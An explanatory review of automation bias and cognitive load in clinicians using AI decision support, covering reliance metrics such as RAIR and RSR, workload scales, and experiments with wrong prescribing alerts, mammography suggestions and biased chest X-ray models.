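# Automation bias and cognitive load in clinicians who use AI decision support

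## What AI-prepared input is, and how reliance, workload and diagnostic error are measured

Clinical decision support systems are programs that help clinicians diagnose and treat patients. Older ones apply rules written by experts, such as a warning when two drugs on a prescription interact. Newer ones use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past cases, and large language models (programs that generate text) now also summarise patient records and draft clinical notes. Clinicians then receive *synthesised input* as well as the patient's data. Synthesised input is a score, list, summary or draft that a program has produced by combining or interpreting the data.

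Accurate AI output can save a clinician work and alert her to something she would have missed, but wrong output can lead her away from a diagnosis she would have made alone. Much of the research on these effects concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself, and *cognitive load*, the demand a task makes on working memory and attention. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Clinicians with little working memory and attention to spare have the most to gain from a program that does part of the thinking, but they may also be the least able to check its output.

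### From alert to finished draft

Kinds of synthesised input differ in how much interpretation has been done before the clinician starts. A model by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues divides the work a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* applies this model to checking medication lists on admission to hospital. Gathering details of the patient's medicines from various sources is acquisition, spotting discrepancies is analysis, and deciding how to resolve them is decision selection.

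Of the kinds of AI-prepared input, an alert does the least of the clinician's work. For example, a program may monitor heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory values and signal when they match a worrying pattern, but the clinician still has to find out what is wrong. She may stop looking at some data, mostly those of patients for whom no alert came. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a proposal for how such systems should divide the work with clinicians, warns that the lack of an alert is not evidence that a patient doesn't have the condition.

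A score or classification condenses the data into one number or label, and the clinician may never look at the underlying data. Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* gives the example of general practitioners who refer patients to a specialist on a positive finding without interpreting the retina photographs themselves. Other tools show the data alongside the result. A clinician using the skin-cancer tool in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* is meant to look at both the picture of the lesion and the label "benign" or "malignant", but she might not look closely at the picture once she has the label.

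A ranked list of diagnoses does more of the clinician's own work, since proposing possible explanations is a large part of diagnosis. A clinician shown five candidates may compare only those and not go back to the history and examination for a finding that fits a sixth.

A record summary reduces what may be hundreds of pages of notes, letters and test results to a few paragraphs. The originals are still a click away, but the clinician may never open them. A summary need not name a diagnosis, so in that respect it interprets less than a ranked list does, but it limits the facts available for every later diagnosis. Greengrass describes a handover summary that keeps the information but still reinforces a mistaken working diagnosis, because it omits the earlier doctor's doubts and alternatives.

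The most fully prepared input is a finished draft, such as a discharge letter, a reply to a patient's message, or a visit note written from a recording of the conversation. The software has already selected and worded the content, often including the assessment and plan. The clinician edits and signs the draft, and may do so without consulting the record or the recording.

### Errors, bias and reasonable trust

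In its 2015 report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care*, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine defined diagnostic error as the failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Experiments usually use a much narrower definition. Participants see an image or a vignette (a written patient case), and any final answer that differs from the reference answer counts as an error. Most of these experiments would not count a correct but late diagnosis as an error.

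*Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), describes the bias as a tendency to over-rely on automation. It leads to two types of error. In a *commission error*, the clinician acts on wrong automated advice, for instance by prescribing a drug that the program wrongly recommends. In an *omission error*, the clinician misses something because the program did not flag it.

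*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less closely because one expects it to be right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when they are at the end of a shift. Complacency differs from automation bias, which means using the system's output in place of one's own judgment, but one often contributes to the other, and a study that records only final answers cannot separate them.

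*Anchoring* is the tendency for the first opinion a person sees to influence their later judgments, and it can occur without AI. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* notes that even random numbers can shift people's estimates, but that a well-founded anchor, such as the true frequency of a disease, can help a diagnostician. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined patients with known heart failure who came to Veterans Affairs emergency departments short of breath (108,000 between 2011 and 2018, according to UCLA Health). When the triage note mentioned the heart failure, physicians were less likely to test for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), or tested later, according to AHRQ's 2023 summary of the same title. Pulmonary embolism was equally common in both groups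 within 30 days, so a lower risk is unlikely to explain the reduced testing. However, the study is observational, and the patients may have differed in ways that the data do not show.

Automation bias requires that evidence against the output was within reach and that the clinician did not look for it or gave it too little weight. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines a commission error as following incorrect advice despite possessing contradictory clinical information. A clinician who had no such evidence within reach does not show automation bias by following wrong output. If a laboratory system displays a wrong potassium value and nothing else in the record contradicts it, every reader will be misled, just as they would be if a colleague had read the number out over the phone.

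She may also have been right to trust the program, and unlucky. If an aid's errors are random, nothing about a case shows whether the aid is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that the best policy is then to follow the aid every time if it does better than the person on average, and never if it does worse. They cite an example from earlier work in which a machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%. A person would need a good reason to overrule that machine, even though following it will sometimes lead to an error. Judging case by case helps only when the errors follow a pattern that a person can recognise, such as occurring with scanner artefacts or with a type of patient missing from the training data.

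Accepting one incorrect output is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. A researcher also has to know what the clinician would have concluded without the output, and measures of reliance differ mainly in how well they establish this.

### Counting reliance

Reliance is behaviour (what a person does with the advice), while trust is an attitude. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a clinician with four minutes per patient may follow a program she does not trust.

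The crudest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the system's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the system's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the system was right. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right on seven. Someone who accepts all ten recommendations scores 70%, and someone who overrides all ten scores 30%. Two people who each accept seven recommendations rely on the AI equally often, but one scores 100% by accepting the seven right ones, while the other scores 40% by accepting the three wrong ones and four of the right ones.

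Schemmer and colleagues therefore have participants decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their decision. The four outcomes that matter all come from cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was initially right.

| First judgment | AI output | Final judgment | Name | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | *a* |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | *b* |
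| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | *c* |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | *d* |

From these come two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

RSR = *c* / (*c* + *d*)

RAIR is the share of cases with a wrong clinician and a right AI in which the clinician adopts the AI's answer. RSR is the share of cases with a right clinician and a wrong AI in which she keeps her own. Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best for both. The outcome *d* also has an older name in medicine, the *negative consultation*: a wrong judgment replaces a correct one after the clinician has seen the output. With *N* for the number of all cases,

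negative consultation rate = *d* / *N*

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measures automation bias by the rate of negative consultations. It reports a rate of about 7% among pathology experts, within the 6% to 11% range it cites from earlier medical research.

Counts of over-reliance depend on how it is defined. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, whatever the person thought beforehand. This includes cases where someone was already wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the competing schemes, including one by Schemmer and colleagues that has no name for such cases because the AI only confirmed an existing mistake. Schemmer and colleagues' narrower count is better for measuring automation bias because it leaves out errors the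 clinician would have made anyway.

The formulas also show how average accuracy can rise while RSR is poor. If clinicians change their answers only where they disagree with the AI and one of the two is right, the change in accuracy is (*a* − *d*) / *N*. In an invented set of 100 cases, two clinicians would each be right in 70 without the AI, and the AI is right in 80. For each clinician, both the clinician and the AI are right in 60 cases, only the AI in 20, only the clinician in 10, and neither in 10. The first clinician accepts 15 of the AI's 20 useful corrections but gives up 8 of the 10 answers on which only she was right. Her accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, with an RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 20%. The second accepts only 7 of the corrections but gives up none of his right answers. His accuracy also rises to 77%, with an RAIR of 35% and an RSR of 100%. A trial that reported only accuracy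 would show no difference between them, even though the AI led the first clinician into eight errors she would not have made alone.

Somebody who copied the AI's every answer would beat both, with 80% accuracy and an RSR of zero. Whenever the AI is more accurate than the clinician, it can correct her in more cases than it can mislead her, so any general increase in following the AI raises average accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues likewise point out that explanations and other additions to AI advice can improve decisions merely by making people accept more of it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a dermatology study, reports that physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with an RSR of 64.6%.

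Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard for *appropriate* reliance, which requires the person with the AI to do better than either alone. In the invented example, neither clinician exceeds the 80% needed to meet it, but a clinician with an RAIR of 75% and an RSR of 70% would reach 82%. The choice of denominator also matters. The first clinician's negative consultation rate of 8% sounds tolerable and her RSR of 20% does not, though both describe the same eight patients.

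For estimates on a scale, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, right and wrong are too coarse. Researchers use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 for people taking advice in general and about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. A high weight is not in itself an error, since moving halfway toward the advice is generally rational if it is independent and well meant.

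All these measures except the agreement fraction need a first judgment made without the AI. Clinicians rarely make one in ordinary work, because the score or summary is usually on the screen when they open the chart. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people who commit to a first answer may anchor on it, so the two-step design can make clinicians look more independent of the AI than they are at work.

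### Cognitive load and how to measure it

According to Greengrass, cognitive load theory originally distinguished three sources of demand. *Intrinsic* load comes from the complexity of the case relative to the clinician's expertise. *Extraneous* load comes from how information and activity are arranged, as when the same blood result appears in four places. *Germane* load is the mental effort that supports learning and builds the patterns by which an expert recognises a disease. Later versions of the theory keep only intrinsic and extraneous load as basic categories and treat germane load as the working memory a person devotes to intrinsic load.

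A program can cut extraneous load without any drawback, but the effect of cutting other kinds of load is harder to judge. *Cognitive offloading*, which means handing recall, search, synthesis or ranking to an external aid, makes the current case easier, but Greengrass argues that filtering information and directing one's attention are skills that clinicians have to keep in practice. Offloading also creates a *verification burden*, the effort of checking the output against the source data and one's own judgment. A summary that saves ten minutes of reading but takes twelve to check saves no time overall. If nobody checks it, the ten minutes are saved, but time measurements don't capture the risk of missing an error.

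The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task people rate six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version they also go through all 15 possible pairs of the six and say which of each pair contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight *w*, the rating is *r*, and

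workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Many studies skip the pairwise comparisons and use the plain average of the six ratings, called the "raw" TLX. The Paas scale, which the educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992, is a single question about mental effort with nine possible answers, from "very, very low" to "very, very high".

Both measures are cheap and quick, but they depend on what people notice about their own effort and don't separate the kinds of cognitive load. A fifteen-point fall on the NASA-TLX may mean that the program removed unnecessary work, or that the clinician skipped some thinking that the patient needed. To distinguish between these, a study has to measure workload and errors in the same sessions and include cases in which the AI output is wrong.

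### An invented case

In this invented case, a man of 61 comes to an emergency department after two days of growing breathlessness. His long record documents heart failure, for which he takes a diuretic (a drug that rids the body of excess fluid), and a prescription he collected a week late. It also contains a note of a phone call to his general practice the day before, reporting that he got home on Sunday after a thirteen-hour flight and that his right calf was sore. Long flights raise the risk of a clot in the deep veins of the leg. Part of such a clot can travel to the lungs as a pulmonary embolism, which can kill and needs a different treatment from heart failure.

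The AI summary accurately lists known heart failure, two days of increasing breathlessness, swollen ankles and a diuretic prescription collected late. The physician reads it carefully, finds it coherent and treats the man for excess fluid. Because of an omission in the summary, the physician makes a diagnostic omission error and doesn't order a scan for a clot.

Reading the summary more carefully would not have helped. The program would produce the same summary for a second man with the same record except that he never flew and his calf does not hurt. However experienced or attentive the physician is, she cannot tell the two men apart from that text. She could scan both, but then she would have to scan every breathless patient with heart failure. Had the summary stated "no recent travel", checking each statement against the record would have led her to the phone note. Because the summary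 does not mention travel, the same check would miss the flight. She has to look beyond the summary by opening the notes, asking the man whether he has travelled, and looking at his legs.

Whether this is automation bias depends on what she would have done without the summary. It is if she normally asks breathless patients about travel but did not this time because the summary looked complete. If the man was too ill to speak and the phone note was in a system the hospital cannot open, she had incomplete information and no available way to correct it. Anchoring may also have played a part, since "known heart failure" was the first thing she read, much as it was in some of the Veterans Affairs triage notes.

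These measures would be hard to apply to her. She made no initial judgment from the full record, so nobody can tell whether she gave up a correct answer or never had one. The summary also offers no diagnosis and contains no false statements, so researchers would have to decide what would make it wrong before they could compute an RSR. She could easily fill in the NASA-TLX, and would probably report that the case was easy.

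## Theory and early experiments on why easier work is checked less

Long before hospitals used AI, psychologists studying control rooms and cockpits noticed that people watch a machine less closely the better it works. Researchers now apply their explanations to clinicians. Later experiments with prescribing software and computer-read electrocardiograms tested parts of these explanations on medical staff and students.

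### From a reliable aid to a missed error

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial control rooms. She argued that engineers automate tasks because they think people do them unreliably, but leave people the parts that nobody has managed to automate. They also ask those people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Hardly anyone can keep close watch for long on a process that almost always runs well. When it does fail, operators have had little recent practice at running it by hand and may not know its current state, so they take over at the hardest moments less prepared than someone who had been doing the job all along.

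Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, apply this argument to clinicians who supervise AI output instead of producing the content themselves. They hypothesize that the verification burden, unlike extraneous load, is part of supervising, so simplifying the screen won't remove it, and that polished text makes checking easy to skip. None of the 21 studies in their review measured verification burden, automation bias or complacency with a validated instrument.

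Bainbridge explains why supervising is hard, but a theory of automation bias must also explain how a competent person misses a particular error. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems. They explained both by where people direct their attention.

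Suppose a junior doctor's prescribing software warns her of dangerous drug combinations. For weeks its warnings are right, and nothing goes wrong when it gives none, so she comes to expect it to be right. Rechecking it has never turned up anything, and she has calls to answer and patients to see, so she shifts her attention to them. She opens the drug reference less often, or reads it without taking it in. Then the software misses an interaction. Her screen looks the same as usual, so nothing prompts her to check, and she signs the prescription. Unless someone traces a harm to that prescription, she never learns of the error and trusts the software as much as before.

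Most of what she did was sensible, given how much work it took to check. Competing work matters too. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention.

Greengrass makes a further distinction for AI that does part of the reasoning. A clinician can let a program recall or rank diagnoses and still check whether the result fits the patient. In what he calls metacognitive offloading, she stops checking and relies on the program to judge whether the reasoning is good enough. His paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

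### How often wrong advice overturned right answers

Goddard and colleagues collected the early evidence in a systematic review of 74 studies, mostly from healthcare and aviation, which they selected from 13,821 search results. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the review in more detail.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a range of 6% to 11% for negative consultations, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one. The range comes from four of the healthcare studies, which recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. Clinicians usually fixed more wrong answers than they introduced. In a 1999 study by Friedman, they changed a wrong diagnosis to the correct one in 12% of cases and did the reverse in 6%. In Westbrook's 2005 study, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians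 went from right to wrong in 7% of cases, or about a quarter of those they had first answered correctly. These studies had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the system, and some clinicians would have changed their minds anyway.

Goddard also pooled four studies that had a comparison group. In three of them, participants read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation, and she counted the cases in which that interpretation was wrong. With the wrong interpretation, or its equivalent in the fourth study, 54% of decisions were wrong, compared with 42% without it. The risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The often-quoted "26% more errors" is therefore an increase of about 12 percentage points over an error rate that was already high without the computer. The fourth study fits the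 question less well because it compared nurses who looked for medication errors using computer-generated orders with nurses who used handwritten ones, and a printed order isn't really advice.

Several things raised or lowered the rate of automation bias in the studies Goddard reviewed:

- People with little experience of the task followed wrong advice more often, though they also gained the most from right advice.
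- Physicians who were unsure of their own diagnosis accepted the system's more readily, as did users who trusted the system more.
- Wrong advice in a prominent place on the screen misled more people.
- People relied on a system more appropriately when it gave an updated confidence level with each piece of advice, or when it described the situation instead of telling them what to do.

Experience with the task and experience with the system seem to have opposite effects. Experienced physicians were better at recognising bad advice, but in one study people used to a particular system monitored it less well. In two studies people made fewer such errors when researchers held them accountable for their decisions, but in a third only people who already felt accountable did better. Many of these findings rest on one or two studies, often with pilots or students.

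### How hard the output is to check

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had generally held that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and found the bias in single tasks too. These were typically diagnostic rather than monitoring tasks, and the automated output was hard to verify.

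In an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, people monitored a system less well when its display was harder to check. The easy version showed gauges with the danger zone marked on the dial, so a glance was enough. The hard version showed only numbers, and people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of measurement.

Clinical decision support outputs vary in how much work they take to check. A clinician can check a warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin by looking at the allergy list. A risk score computed from forty laboratory values and vital signs is harder to check. She can look at the values but can't redo the calculation in her head, so she has to form her own estimate of the risk and compare it with the score, which then saves her no work. The more information a program combines into a result, the more of the original task she has to repeat to check it.

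Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias seems to be associated with the cognitive load of a decision, and that reducing the load might therefore reduce the bias. Their evidence was weak because researchers reported the bias in very different ways, and few tested whether its rate differed significantly from that in a control condition.

### The prescribing experiment

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues made that comparison for prescribing alerts in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree nine short patient histories and a list of medicines to prescribe for each. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Students could look up any medicine in a drug reference built into the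 simulated system.

The software gave no alerts for three of the histories, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly warned of the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, the researchers made the software miss the dangerous medicine and falsely warn about a safe one. The students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference.

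Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous medicine, and a commission error if they left out the safe medicine because of the false warning. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, later checked the same students' computer logs to see who had opened the reference page for the dangerous medicine.

| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine | Opened the page on the dangerous medicine |
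|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.1% | 7.4% | 47.1% |
| correct | 8.3% | 5.3% | 44.2% |
| wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% | 15.4% |

(The last column leaves out histories in which the researchers interrupted the students.)

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors that students made without the software, and wrong alerts made students do worse than they did without it. The size of the harm is uncertain, partly because every history with wrong alerts combined a missed danger with a false alarm. A student who had dealt with the false alarm may have thought she had found the problem and stopped looking. She might have caught more dangers if the software had missed them without also raising a false alarm. These percentages also do not apply to a hospital ward, because half of the alerts were wrong and the students had little experience of prescribing.

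The logs show that students opened the page on the dangerous medicine about as often with correct alerts as with no alerts, probably because the warning named that medicine and linked to its page. When the warning named a different medicine, few students looked up the dangerous one. Among those who did, 46% prescribed it anyway, compared with 35% of those who opened the page when there were no alerts. Of the students who opened the page that contradicted a false alarm, 46% still left out the safe medicine. Earlier researchers had called this kind of error "looking but not seeing".

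Unopened pages explain only part of the extra omissions. Without the interrupted histories, students prescribed 47% of the dangerous medicines with no alerts and 77% with wrong alerts, a gap of 30 percentage points. A rough calculation from the logs suggests that if students had opened the right page equally often in both conditions, and their error rates had otherwise stayed the same, the gap would have shrunk by only 7 to 12 points, depending on which condition's error rates are used. The calculation is rough because students who look things up may also be more careful in other ways.

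Most of the remaining gap comes from students who never opened the page. Among them, 57% prescribed the dangerous medicine when there were no alerts and 83% did when the alerts were wrong. Some students evidently spotted the danger from their own knowledge when they had no alerts, and fewer did when they had them. That fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which people withdraw attention as well as skip steps. A hospital that only counts how often clinicians open the source data may therefore miss much of the decline in checking.

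The same group, Lyell and colleagues, had meanwhile tested whether high cognitive load was behind the errors. Students who made omission errors had instead experienced significantly lower load than students who did not. This does not establish that low load causes errors, because looking up medicines takes effort, and students who skipped it may have found the task easier as a result.

### Overload and relief

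Discussions of workload often merge two claims. The first is that overload pushes clinicians to rely on an aid, because they have no attention left for checking its output. The second is that the relief an aid gives reduces checking, because the case looks settled and the clinician doesn't look further even if she has time. Both can be true of the same clinician on the same day. A lighter workload should help with the overload, but it may do nothing for a clinician who thinks there is nothing left to find.

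Theory gives good reasons to expect that overload matters. Greengrass notes that when a case demands more than working memory can hold, clinicians consider fewer explanations, settle on one too early and become less sensitive to evidence against it. Bailey and Scerbo's result with the gauges also suggests this, as does the finding that complacency occurs when people have several tasks.

Other experiments did not find the expected effect. Goddard describes a 2007 study by Xu in which people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because the difficulty made them inspect the data more closely. In the prescribing experiment, students made automation bias errors about as often with eight medicines and seventeen pieces of information as with three medicines and six pieces. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no difference. Lyell and colleagues suspect that their complex histories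 were not hard enough, because students working without alerts missed about as many dangers in the simple histories as in the complex ones. They also cite an experiment by Goddard and her colleagues with general practitioners. Without advice, the doctors did worse on difficult cases than on easier ones, but they were no more likely to follow wrong advice on the difficult cases.

Findings on time pressure are mixed as well. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice in which people relied more on automation when time was short, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. Reliance may fall because taking in advice takes time, so a person in a hurry may go with her first impression. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' own study did not make automation bias errors more often under time pressure, but those errors were larger. Goddard planned to give some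 general practitioners only 20 to 30 seconds per decision, but she dropped the comparison because too few took part.

The prescribing logs are the most direct evidence for the claim about relief. Even among students who consulted the drug reference, those with alerts spent a smaller share of their time reading it than those without. Students who made omission errors also had lower cognitive load, which fits the claim, though the lower load could be a result of not checking. According to Goddard's review, people monitor a system less well when it is highly but not perfectly reliable, and can do better with a less reliable one that keeps them alert.

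On this evidence, the presence of an aid reduces checking even when people are not overloaded. It is less clear whether overload makes the problem worse, because the clinical experiments that varied difficulty or interruptions did so only mildly and in a quiet simulation. Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that designers reduce cognitive load may still be right for clinicians who want to check but can't, though it is less useful for clinicians like the students who missed a danger and found the work easy.

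### How accurate an aid has to be

An aid that clinicians check too little can still do more good than harm, depending on how often it is right and what they do when they disagree with it. RAIR and RSR describe how clinicians respond to those disagreements.

Suppose a clinician is right in 75% of cases on her own. The AI's errors are independent of hers, meaning that it is no more likely to be wrong in the cases she gets wrong than in the others. She changes her answer only when the two disagree. Her RAIR is 0.64 and her RSR is 0.65, the latter close to what Chanda and colleagues measured in their dermatology study. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, then she is wrong and the AI right in 0.25*p* of cases, and she accepts 64% of these corrections. She is right and the AI wrong in 0.75(1 − *p*) of cases, and she gives up her right answer in 35% of these. So

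gain = 0.25*p* × 0.64 = 0.16*p*

loss = 0.75(1 − *p*) × 0.35 = 0.2625(1 − *p*)

accuracy with the AI = 0.75 + 0.16*p* − 0.2625(1 − *p*)

Gain and loss are equal when *p* = 0.2625 / 0.4225, or about 0.62, so the AI raises her accuracy only if it is right in more than about 62% of cases. If it is right in 90% of cases, it corrects 144 of her wrong answers in every 1,000 cases and causes her to get 26 others wrong, which raises her accuracy to about 87%. If it is right in 50%, it corrects 80 and causes 131 errors, and her accuracy falls to about 70%.

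An AI can therefore help the clinician a little even when it is less accurate than she is, as one with 65% accuracy would here. But even with the AI that is 90% accurate, she does worse than the AI would alone.

The calculation treats her RSR as fixed, but the attention account suggests it falls as she gets used to a reliable aid. Suppose that after a year with the 90% AI her RSR has dropped from 0.65 to 0.30. Her accuracy falls only from 87% to 84%, which neither she nor her hospital is likely to notice. Then she uses the AI on a group of patients for whom it is right only half the time, perhaps because its training data contained few people like them. With her old RSR she would have been right in 70% of these cases. Now she is right in about 57%, well below the 75% she would manage alone if her skills had not faded.

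The clinician's and the AI's errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since an unusual presentation or a poor image can mislead both. Of 1,000 cases, the clinician gets 250 wrong on her own. If the AI is also wrong in 200 of these, it can correct at most 50, and she accepts 32 of those corrections. To break even, the AI must mislead her in no more than 32 of the 750 cases she gets right, so it can be wrong in only about 91 of them. With the 200 shared errors, that allows 291 errors in total, so the AI has to be right in about 71% of cases, compared with 62% if the errors were independent.

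If the AI were instead right in every case that she gets wrong, the threshold would drop to about 54%. So two aids with the same overall accuracy can differ in value, depending on whether their mistakes overlap with the clinician's. When she and the AI make the same mistake, she may also take the agreement as confirmation and stop checking.

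## Experiments with wrong scores and classifications

Researchers study how clinicians respond to wrong AI output by planting errors, because an accurate program makes few mistakes and nobody can tell at the time which outputs are wrong. They take cases with a known answer, attach a wrong score or label to some of them, and count how often clinicians accept it. They may use an outdated model or no AI at all, since they are measuring the human response.

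Researchers make the AI wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate, so that each volunteer sees enough wrong outputs. They also have to deceive the volunteers, who would check every output if they knew some were falsified. Volunteers know only what the researchers tell them about the program, whereas hospital staff may have heard from colleagues where it tends to fail. The experiments also put no patient at risk. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on physicians' use of diagnostic advice, lists this as a limitation because a web-based tool poorly captures the risk in a decision. Volunteers may check less because a mistake harms nobody, or more because they know someone is scoring them.

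### Twelve wrong suggestions among fifty mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. For each mammogram, the supposed AI suggested a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide on next steps, such as a biopsy. The suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

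The table combines the accuracy figures with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the radiological society that published the study. The figures for average experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a report by a radiology news site.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Chose the right category when the AI was right | Chose the right category when the AI was wrong |
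|---|---|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right, and a very experienced one got five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests. They were also less confident in their own ratings.

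According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 10 correct suggestions at the start served to make the system credible. If a radiologist began with no idea how good the AI was and saw it get 10 out of 10 right, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, would put the chance that the next suggestion is right at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. Trusting the AI at first was therefore fairly reasonable. But it was right for only 28 of the next 40 mammograms, or 70%, and the radiologists could have noticed the drop mainly through their own reading of the images. Something similar could happen if a program works well for a year and then gets worse after the hospital buys a new scanner.

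The radiologists also read faster as the experiment went on, according to figures in the RSNA release. They may have been checking less or getting used to the task.

The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the fall from about 80% to 20% reflects both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right alone, correct suggestions added 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away 40.

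With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 62% of mammograms right. With 3% wrong, she would get about 78% right if she followed each wrong suggestion just as readily. She might follow them more readily, though, because people tend to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. Because of its high error rate, the experiment probably overstates how many errors a real system would cause, but it may understate how likely a radiologist is to miss each wrong suggestion.

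The scoring rule also affects which answers count as errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment in which residents read breast images, grouped the five BI-RADS categories into benign, intermediate and malignant. If the AI misled a resident from category 4 to category 5, the answer would still count as correct under this grouping, but not in an experiment that required the exact category.

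### Respiratory failure, with and without explanations

In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues measured how clinicians performed with and without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians in 13 US states read vignettes about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They did two vignettes without AI and six with an AI model's predictions. AuntMinnieEurope reports 572 participants, but the *JAMA* paper counts only 457 who entered the randomised comparison and completed at least one vignette.

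Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one, which might, for instance, predict pneumonia for everyone above a certain age. Some clinicians also saw image explanations, which mark the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| AI model | Clinicians' accuracy with predictions only | Clinicians' accuracy with predictions and image explanations |
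|---|---|---|
| standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| systematically biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by about 11. Adding an explanation recovered only about 2 of the 11 points, which was not statistically significant. The explanation should have helped clinicians spot the bias, because it showed the model relying on an irrelevant part of the image. But two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI model could be systematically biased with respect to patient demographics, so many may not have thought to look for it.

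These figures allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel the benefit. Suppose a hospital's model works like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for a share *q* of them. Without explanations, gain and loss are equal when

2.9 × (1 − *q*) = 11.3 × *q*

which gives a *q* of about 20%. If the model were biased for more than one patient in five, clinicians would do better without it. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could still miss serious harm to a smaller group, because the gains for everyone else would hide it.

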